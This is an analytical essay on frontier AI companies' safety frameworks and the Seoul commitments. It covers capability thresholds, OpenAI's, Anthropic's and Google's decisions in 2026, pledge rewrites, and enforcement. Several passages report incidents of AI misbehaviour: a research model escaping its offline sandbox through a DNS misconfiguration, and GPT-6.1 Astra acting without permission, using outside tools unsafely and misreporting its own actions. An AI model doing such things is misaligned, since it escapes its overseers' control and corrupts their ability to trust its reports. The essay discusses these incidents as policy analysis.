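| Meta | Spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill | Spread of high-impact weapons to highly skilled groups, or development of new ones | What people could do without the model |

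Meta lists outcomes that it wants to prevent. It promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical level, which means the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario leading to one of those outcomes.

These differences could lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose a new model enables biology graduates in a supervised trial to make a known dangerous agent but gives no useful help with releasing it, and a rival already sells a model that does the same. OpenAI would have to rate the new model High, because nobody had such a tool in 2021. Anthropic's wording leaves the answer unclear, because the model helps with making a weapon but not with deploying it. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much extra harm to expect. Meta could argue that its model enabled nothing unique and keep developing it, though its lower levels, which depend on how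 much help a model gives, might still require some safeguards.

The baseline matters most when companies are racing. If a company compares its model with whatever is already on sale, each dangerous release makes the next one look more acceptable. OpenAI avoids this by using a fixed date as its baseline, but as the years pass, this counts more and more ordinary models as dangerous.

### SaferAI's scores

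The frameworks look even weaker when compared with the rules of older dangerous industries. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) drew 65 criteria from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The March 2026 version covers the same twelve frameworks as METR's comparison. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

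The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for no mention at all, to 100%, for an exemplary provision. A company that wrote "we may" scored lower than one that wrote "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance, and two more then checked every score for consistency. They published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company can dispute a specific judgement.

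Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also combined the best score on each criterion, and found that a company that adopted the best existing provisions would score 54%, three times the median.

At least one company has already made each of the stronger promises, which weakens the excuse that the field is too young for them. But the excuse has some force for thresholds, because they belong to the group on analysing and evaluating risks, where even the combined best practice reached only 39%.

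The largest gap is the lack of a risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company will accept, stated as a severity and a probability. Thresholds should follow from it, because a model becomes too dangerous when it pushes the risk above that maximum. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%. OpenAI describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say what chance of such harm it would accept, so nobody can work out whether its thresholds are too high.

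Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. OpenAI and Anthropic had each allowed themselves to judge their safeguards against those of competitors. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if a rival had already released equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

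The researchers acknowledge that the scores have limits. They deliberately chose an ambitious benchmark, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what it should. A company earns credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Above all, the scores measure documents, so a careless company that writes well will score higher than a careful one that publishes little.

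xAI shows how far the two can diverge. Its framework of August 2025 had one of the clearest thresholds in the industry, a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model for coding.

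### OpenAI's year

OpenAI had more thresholds to answer for in 2026 than its rivals, and it has explained its decisions at some length.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with added safeguards | It treated the model as High in cybersecurity |
| After the July attack on Hugging Face | Paused reinforcement learning, training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | It wanted to secure its research systems |
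| 7 August | Paused work on GPT-6 Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and restricted its advanced cyber abilities | Benchmarks and expert assessments |
| 20 September | Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet |
| 28 September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its authority and misreported its actions |

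The threshold influenced the February decision. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief, reported in December that the company was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk. But reaching the threshold did not stop the release, and it may not have brought all the safeguards that OpenAI had promised. Gallagher reports that OpenAI conceded, on page 29 of the model's safety report, that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that safeguards against a misbehaving model applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to test. Two outside critics concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, and the dispute later became a legal one as well, under California's SB 53. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique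 of the 2025 version, interprets the framework as the critics do, as requiring those safeguards once a model reaches High cyber capability.

OpenAI's Astra is the best evidence that a threshold can affect a company. A model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because the model might have seen the answers in training, the company built another test from 20 recent flaws, during which Astra also exploited two previously unknown ones. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

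OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. Instead, it gave its model Astra the most serious rating, which counts against the view that a company will always judge its models to fall just below its own threshold. On 7 August, the day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical, OpenAI responded to the rating by extending its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. The attack on Hugging Face may have made the company more cautious, but Astra was not involved in that attack, and the new rule applied only to Astra.

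The threshold did not keep Astra off the market. On 1 September OpenAI announced both that the model was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. One piece of evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI has other layers of defence behind those refusals, but it had never published a pass mark, so nobody can say whether 91.5% was enough. Most customers received a restricted version, and a small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first.

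The online critique had noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. OpenAI did much of that work in August, after the possibility of such a model had arisen. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company also concluded that it needed to go beyond the framework and began rewriting its rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

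### Pauses and a shelved release

The Hugging Face attack is a more likely cause of OpenAI's two-week training pause than Astra's possible rating. In August the company gave both as reasons for slowing down, but in September it described the pause as following the attack and as a chance to secure its systems. The two causes are harder to separate for the largest planned training run, which stayed on hold until 28 August, after OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place.

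The September halt was a response to an incident in training, not to a test result. A research model that was supposed to be offline exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this was a top-priority alert, the teams missed that target.

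The halt lasted 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, but none of these led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within its limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe, and it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves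 next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

The earlier Astra's rating may still have mattered indirectly, because a tendency to exceed instructions is more dangerous in a model that can break into well-defended systems. Outside pressure may also have mattered. Rai notes that AI companies were facing growing scrutiny, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development earlier that month. But OpenAI's own tests found the faults, and the company gave up a planned product because of them, though no published threshold required it to.

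On the day the press reported the decision, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. A threshold lets a company go ahead until a test shows danger, whereas a safety case requires it to argue beforehand that going ahead is safe. OpenAI would still be judging its own argument unless somebody else reviewed it.

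### Judgements at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's most important decision in 2026 was its finding that its models had reached one of its biological and chemical thresholds but not the next, which concerns novel weapons. It reported this in its system cards, which it publishes with new models. The findings came from the company's own assessments, and no incident or outside demand seems to have prompted them. Outsiders have little means of checking them.

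Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote in a passage that Gallagher quotes that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing certain thresholds would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. He added that he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. In February, Anthropic removed its core promise to pause, which eased the pressure but also removed much of the restraint.

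Anthropic has since delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for new frontier models by six weeks, and said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If no safety incident prompted the delay, the cause could still have been a threshold, public calls for a slower pace or a commercial reason.

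A threshold cannot restrain a company that treats a new model as an old one and so does not test it again. Google faced a dispute over whether a new test was due. It promises fresh evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where the standard model had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further ones and found the model safe to launch.

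### Who else could set the limits?

The usual defence of management-based rules, including self-set thresholds, is that firms know their own risks better than a regulator does. Gallagher, a critic of the companies, attributes a version of this view to Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53 may be stronger for leaving the content of frameworks open while the technology is changing so fast. The events of 2026 partly support him, since a regulator writing detailed rules a year earlier would have had trouble foreseeing that AI agents would attack another company during a security test. But OpenAI did not foresee it either. Before July it had not applied its monitoring to every run in which a model used tools, because it had thought other work riskier.

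The main objection is about incentives, and better knowledge does not remove it. A company that decides where the threshold is, whether it has crossed it and what to do next can relax any of these decisions when a release is worth enough. In July 2024, two months after Seoul, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors in expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 is partial evidence against this prediction, because the company accepted delays and dropped a release. Its critics can reply that it did so after public embarrassment over its own models, and that most of the delays lasted weeks.

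Outside evaluators can help with part of this problem. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the move to political pressure, and the agreements came around the same time as a lawsuit by the state of California over OpenAI's safety record. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought nobody had forced the company. He welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

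Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. This gives the public a better source than the company's own account, but it gives Apollo no say over where OpenAI sets its thresholds or whether it releases a model.

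OpenAI has itself asked for something closer to the common thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul and did not deliver. In a proposal that InfoCom reported on 1 December, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested shared limits on how capable AI systems may become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI's pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

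The proposal also shows how hard it would be to agree on a common measure. OpenAI wants to base the limits largely on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

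## What happens when a company rewrites its pledge?

The Seoul signatories promised to follow frameworks that they can rewrite. AGORA's copy of the text lets their approaches "evolve" if they explain the changes in public.

A ban on changes would probably have produced vaguer frameworks, because companies would avoid writing down figures they could never correct. But the clause allowing changes sets no notice period, so a company may announce a change on the day it takes effect. The company must give reasons, though these need not be scientific, and nobody outside the company has to approve a change that lowers a standard.

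The clause also leaves unclear how much may change. It covers the companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and paragraph IV contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below the thresholds. On a narrow reading, a company may change how it tests and protects its models but must still keep that promise. On a wide reading, everything in those paragraphs is an approach that may change, and only the broad outcomes, such as managing risks effectively, stay fixed. The quoted phrase favours the wide reading, although that reading would leave very little of the pledge permanent. The question became practical in February 2026.

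### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level pairs a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they call for. Anthropic put its models of the time at ASL-2 and promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, Anthropic called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

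METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, five of them from 2026. The table compares the three that matter most for the pause: the original, version 2.2 (2025) and version 3.0 (2026).

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | "Commit to pause" whenever safeguards fall behind | "Will pause training" of models that need ASL-3 security until it is in place | Will delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
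| Dangerous models from rivals | No excuse for Anthropic's own | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards | Anthropic "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations alone |
| Notice of changes | Before Anthropic implements them | Before they take effect | Before or on the day they take effect |

The promise had gained an exception before 2026. In 2023 Anthropic allowed for a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and only in consultation with governments. By version 2.2 of its policy, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

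Version 3.0 made Anthropic's commitments depend on its rivals as a general rule. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That promise lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies if even one serious rival is close behind and careless about safety.

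Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, so the results were a weak argument for others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. As an example, it cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Gallagher quotes a blunter remark to TIME by Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

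Anthropic also strengthened parts of the policy. It now has to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models, including the risk that remains after safeguards. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on the policy, must both approve the report. In April it gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The public may learn more from these reports than it did under the old policy, but Anthropic has replaced a substantive commitment with procedural ones that don't oblige it to stop.

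Under the narrow reading of the Seoul clause, version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV, because Anthropic may now go ahead with a model whose risks exceed the level it recommends for the industry. Version 2.2 opened with a statement that the policy helped to satisfy the company's Seoul commitments, which the introduction to version 3.0 leaves out.

### Thresholds that moved

A company can also loosen a promise by changing when it applies. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the lower threshold for automated AI research was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. Version 3.0 replaced it with a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By version 3.4, in July 2026, a model had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress had to double for reasons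 that probably included automation.

The July text also excludes cases where AI only keeps research at its usual speed. If research would have slowed to half that speed without AI, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress would not indicate, and it concedes that the threshold has been hard to define. Version 3.0 still covers part of what the entry-level threshold did, through a separate threshold for models in a position to sabotage a company's work.

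The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons became stricter in one way and looser in another. In February it applied to a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May it has been stricter because the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19, but looser because the model must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that gave experts substantial help without replacing a specialist could cross the February threshold but not the May one. Anthropic's finding in 2026 that its models had not reached this threshold therefore means different things before and after 26 May.

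### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause is stricter than Anthropic's footnote from the same spring because it requires a rival to have released a system, not just to be on track to reach a threshold.

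The same rewrite removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks, and OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its product rules. The rewrite also introduced written reports on whether safeguards work. OpenAI said the changes would focus the framework on the most serious risks and make its criteria clearer.

Google DeepMind revised its framework in February and September 2025. In February, the company treated safety as a global public good and said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards lose much of their value unless they are widespread. For example, a thief who cannot steal one company's model can steal a similar one elsewhere. The company also recommended stronger security at particular thresholds and began to plan for models that deceive their developers. In September, it added a threshold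 for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

Meta had little need for a separate clause. Its first framework, also from February 2025, set its critical level at what a model would "uniquely enable", so a model that only matched a rival's would not reach it. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted Meta and the other three among the companies that had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

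### Who stops first?

Anthropic defends competitor clauses by arguing that a company pausing alone could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose influence and its place in safety research. Critics fear that if every company's restraint depends on the others, no company will act first.

A simple game between the invented companies Alder and Birch illustrates both arguments, this time with both models above their thresholds. The companies are competing for a market worth 10. If both release now, or both wait until their models are safe, they split it. If only one releases now, it takes the whole market. A dangerous model on sale costs each company 3, through lawsuits, new regulation or harm to its own staff and customers. A second dangerous model adds no further cost, because an attacker needs only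 one. Each cell shows Alder's result first.

| | Birch pauses | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | 5, 5 | −3, 7 |
| **Alder releases** | 7, −3 | 2, 2 |

Alder does better by releasing, whether Birch pauses (7 instead of 5) or releases (2 instead of −3). The same is true of Birch, so both release and get 2, although each would get 5 if both paused. If Alder alone keeps an unconditional promise to pause, its payoff falls from 2 to −3 and the danger stays the same. Anthropic wants to avoid this situation.

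Now suppose each company promises to pause if the other does. Both keep their word if both pause, but also if both release, because neither paused. The promises make the better outcome possible but don't guarantee it. A clause that merely lets a company loosen its safeguards when a rival does, like Anthropic's footnote or OpenAI's allowance, is weaker still, because it doesn't assure the rival that its restraint would be matched. Anthropic's newer promise to match careful competitors offers some assurance, but it requires strong evidence about all of them. If Birch adopted the same wording, each company could wait for the other's evidence.

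A short pause is one way out. Suppose the results in the table accrue evenly over a year, and Alder pauses for one month, saying that it will resume unless Birch joins. Alder loses about 0.4 during that month. If Birch joins, Alder gains 2.75 over the remaining eleven months, so the offer is worth making if Alder sees more than about a 15% chance of success. Birch has a reason to accept, because joining would give it 5 a year and refusing would return it to 2. But this works only if each company can quickly see what the other is doing, since a company that secretly continues gets 7. It also assumes that Alder's customers come back. If a month's absence gave Birch a lasting lead, Alder would need much better odds.

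Companies have gone first for short periods, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI did so without knowing its rivals' standards, and this lack of information makes the game hard to escape.

The game also depends on the assumption, which favours Anthropic, that a second dangerous model adds no danger. That is plausible for misuse, because an attacker can switch to whichever model is available. It is much less plausible for a model that might sabotage its developer or escape its control, because each such model is a separate chance of disaster. In that case, one company's pause would remove some of the risk even if its rival carried on. A competitor clause that covers all risks is therefore too broad, and companies would have a better argument if they limited theirs to misuse.

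Another difficulty is that any developer can consider itself responsible and its rivals careless. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that rivals' models should not count when it judged its own, "to avoid a 'race to the bottom'". In 2026 it gave up the promise because of rivals, while acknowledging that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

### Adaptation or retreat?

The Seoul clause permits both adaptation and retreat, so outsiders need at least a change log to tell them apart. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and they point out that legitimate adaptation is hard to distinguish from weakening without a log. Anthropic keeps old versions of its pledge online and logs each update, which makes it easier to criticise than companies that do neither.

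A company's change log can be incomplete. On its web page, Anthropic describes version 2.1, of March 2025, as a set of minor updates and mentions a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Only the log inside the policy records that this commitment replaced an older promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. The page has marked-up comparisons for several small updates but none for version 3.0, perhaps because a complete rewrite would be unreadable in that form. The weapons thresholds in version 2.2 covered radiological and nuclear weapons, while those in version 3.0 cover only chemical and biological ones. This change appears in neither the log nor the announcement.

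Stated reasons are most convincing when they fit the change and others can check them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying that rushed tests were worse. The new rule was more convenient for Anthropic, but the company admitted the lapse and gave a technical reason. The reasons for version 3.0 are mixed. Uncertainty about tests is the kind of scientific reason foreseen in the Seoul text, but the political climate and the behaviour of rivals are not. Anthropic gave all three reasons openly in its announcement but never used the word "pause". Five weeks later it clarified that it remained free to pause, and under the current policy it "would strongly consider" doing so, which is a statement of intention that nobody could show the company had broken.

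Advance notice would give employees, governments and rivals time to object. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect. Under the previous version, Anthropic had promised to update the public text before any change took effect, and it may have kept that promise by a few hours. Version 3.0 relaxed the rule to allow publication on the day a change takes effect.

The timing of a rewrite is the most revealing test of it, but has to be interpreted with care. In May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 safeguards into operation, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required protection against employees with access to the systems that handle its model weights. The company argued that attackers were more likely to trick a released model than to steal one, and that few employees could carry out a theft. This is a serious argument, but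 Anthropic cited no new finding to explain why it had become persuasive just as the standard was about to apply.

Version 3.0 removed the entry-level research threshold two weeks after Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed it. But crossing it would not have forced a pause. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the risks of a misaligned model were under control. The company was already publishing reports on sabotage. The higher thresholds could have stopped Anthropic, because they called for protection against states. Anthropic says that it rewrote the policy before reaching them, and nothing in its log contradicts this. It therefore dropped the promise to pause when the promise still constrained it little, and before anyone could learn whether it would have kept it.

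## What can make a company keep a voluntary pledge?

When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it rewrote its policy and defended the change in public. If it had instead left the promise in place and ignored it, the Seoul commitments would have provided for no response. They don't appoint anyone to monitor the signatories, give outsiders a way to complain or set a penalty. The 60 British parliamentarians who thought Google had broken its word could only write an open letter, which no official had to rule on and Google did not have to answer.

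The way the text came about explains much of this. Two governments announced it, and neither had the power to police companies in California, Abu Dhabi or Beijing. A monitor would have needed staff, money and access to unreleased models, and any company that disliked the terms could have declined to join. The summits have no permanent secretariat and each host sets its own agenda, so nobody was responsible for listing the missing frameworks when the Paris deadline arrived.

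The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network* reports that governments at the same summit agreed their new AI safety agencies would share information and research. The agencies were possible monitors, but neither that deal nor the company pledges made them responsible for checking the companies.

### When a costly promise holds

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if breaking it would cost more. Let C be the cost of keeping the promise, p the chance that others detect a breach, and L the loss that follows if they do. The company keeps its word when

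C < p × L

The economist Gary Becker used similar reasoning in 1968 to analyse crime. To apply it here, suppose that an invented company, Alder, has a model above the company's own threshold. Adequate safeguards would delay the release by three months and cost Alder $300 million in profit. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | p | L | p × L | Cheaper course for Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
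| Only outsiders watch, and a breach brings bad press | 20% | $50 million | $10 million | Break the promise |
| An auditor works inside, and a breach brings bad press | 90% | $50 million | $45 million | Break the promise |
| Only outsiders watch, and a breach brings fines and lost contracts | 20% | $1 billion | $200 million | Break the promise |
| An auditor works inside, and a breach brings fines and lost contracts | 90% | $1 billion | $900 million | Keep the promise |

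With these figures, neither an auditor nor a heavy penalty is enough without the other.

Other people also have to agree that what the auditor found is a breach. Suppose the promise in the last row is so loosely worded that they agree only one time in four. Then p falls from 90% to 22.5%, the expected loss falls to $225 million, and Alder does better by breaking its promise. The phrase "as appropriate" in the Seoul text makes a breach harder to establish in the same way.

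Publishing a framework is a much easier promise to keep, and anyone can see whether a company has kept it. With p close to 100%, even a small loss should have been enough to make companies publish. Yet by METR's count, eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework in December 2025. For those eight, the loss must have been tiny, or publishing must have been more of a burden than it appears, perhaps because critics can quote a published standard.

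The Seoul text also allows a third option, rewriting the promise. If the criticism for doing so would cost Alder $40 million, Alder doesn't keep its promise in any of the four situations. It quietly breaks the promise in the first and rewrites it in the other three, including the one with the auditor and the heavy penalty. Better enforcement would therefore achieve little unless it also made sudden rewriting harder, for example by requiring several months' notice.

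The condition leaves out several factors. Some leaders would hold back a dangerous model even if nobody could find out. But profits from a release arrive at once, while a penalty may come years later, after the executives responsible have left. A penalty also cannot exceed what a company owns, and a catastrophe could cause more damage than that. The calculation is most useful for asking whether a pledge would hold without goodwill.

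### Press, customers and staff

Rankings and news reports are the most common substitutes. They work well on failures visible from outside, such as a missing framework or a late safety report. Google eventually named the outside groups that had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was easy to do. Bad publicity has been weaker where complying would be harder. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an overall F in its Summer 2026 index, and that September xAI's founder, Elon Musk, signed a new safety accord at the White House.

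Business customers could hold an AI company to its pledge by writing safety terms into their contracts, then leaving or suing if the company breaks them. But a safety framework mainly protects people other than the customer. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents gains little from the supplier's precautions against bioweapons, so it has little reason to pay extra for them. There is no well-known case of a large customer leaving a signatory over a broken Seoul pledge.

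Investors usually want a model released, but they also bear the losses if the release goes wrong. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". American securities law also lets investors sue over important false statements in a prospectus, so a company that repeated a safety promise there would give the promise legal weight that it lacks in the Seoul text.

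Employees are best placed to notice a broken pledge because they see the test results. They can object internally, refuse to do the work, or go to a regulator or a journalist. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, OpenAI ignored staff who raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. The newspaper had seen company emails. But its report came out in late September, more than two months after the attack, so it could only add to the consequences for the company.

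Whistleblowers would need a safe way to report concerns before then. The governments that signed a declaration in Paris in November 2026 promised confidential channels for employees who report systemic risks on reasonable grounds, and SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers in California.

### Government testers and government money

Official testing makes it more likely that a broken pledge will be detected, and both the British and American institutes have tested models. However, they test by agreement with the companies and depend on them for access, which gives the institutes a reason not to embarrass them. Google gave the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, and the institute had no power to object. Testing can substitute for enforcement only if somebody else acts on the findings.

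Governments are also large customers, so they could refuse to buy from a company that breaks its framework, much as a customer could enforce a contract but with far more money at stake. There is little sign that any government has used its budget to enforce the Seoul commitments, although the United States has put economic pressure on AI companies in other ways. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a de facto market ban. It also cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as evidence that officials with wide discretion can abuse their power. If a government could punish a company for breaking a vague pledge, it could also use the pledge as a pretext to punish the company for something else.

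Government pressure can also disappear after an election. In November 2024, with Donald Trump about to return to office, FedScoop asked the sixteen companies that had accepted President Biden's commitments whether they would keep them. *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which doesn't mean they had abandoned their promises. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings expected companies to face less federal pressure to act in the public interest. Nothing in the commitments could replace that pressure.

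### Three new pledges in ten weeks

Companies made or endorsed three further sets of promises between 29 September and 4 December 2026. None of them came from the summit series.

The first came from the White House. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers, under which each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced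 a way to enforce it.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls, and each company "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review its compliance, according to the White House statement carried by CNA (2026). That last commitment is hard to break, because a company need only try to hold the meeting. The first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, whereas the Seoul signatories had 265 days to publish a framework. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that the repercussions for missing them, if any, are unknown.

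President Macron hosted the second, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. Its only connection with the Paris summit of February 2025 is the host and the city. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), it continued talks that leaders and AI companies had held at the G7 meeting in Évian in June. The French presidency said it brought company commitments together for the first time in support of a coordinated international response. That is hard to reconcile with the text, since Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid the groundwork.

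Accounts of who signed differ. The presidency counted executives from seven companies at the meeting. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine governments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. The Call remained open to new signatories, which may explain part of the difference. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

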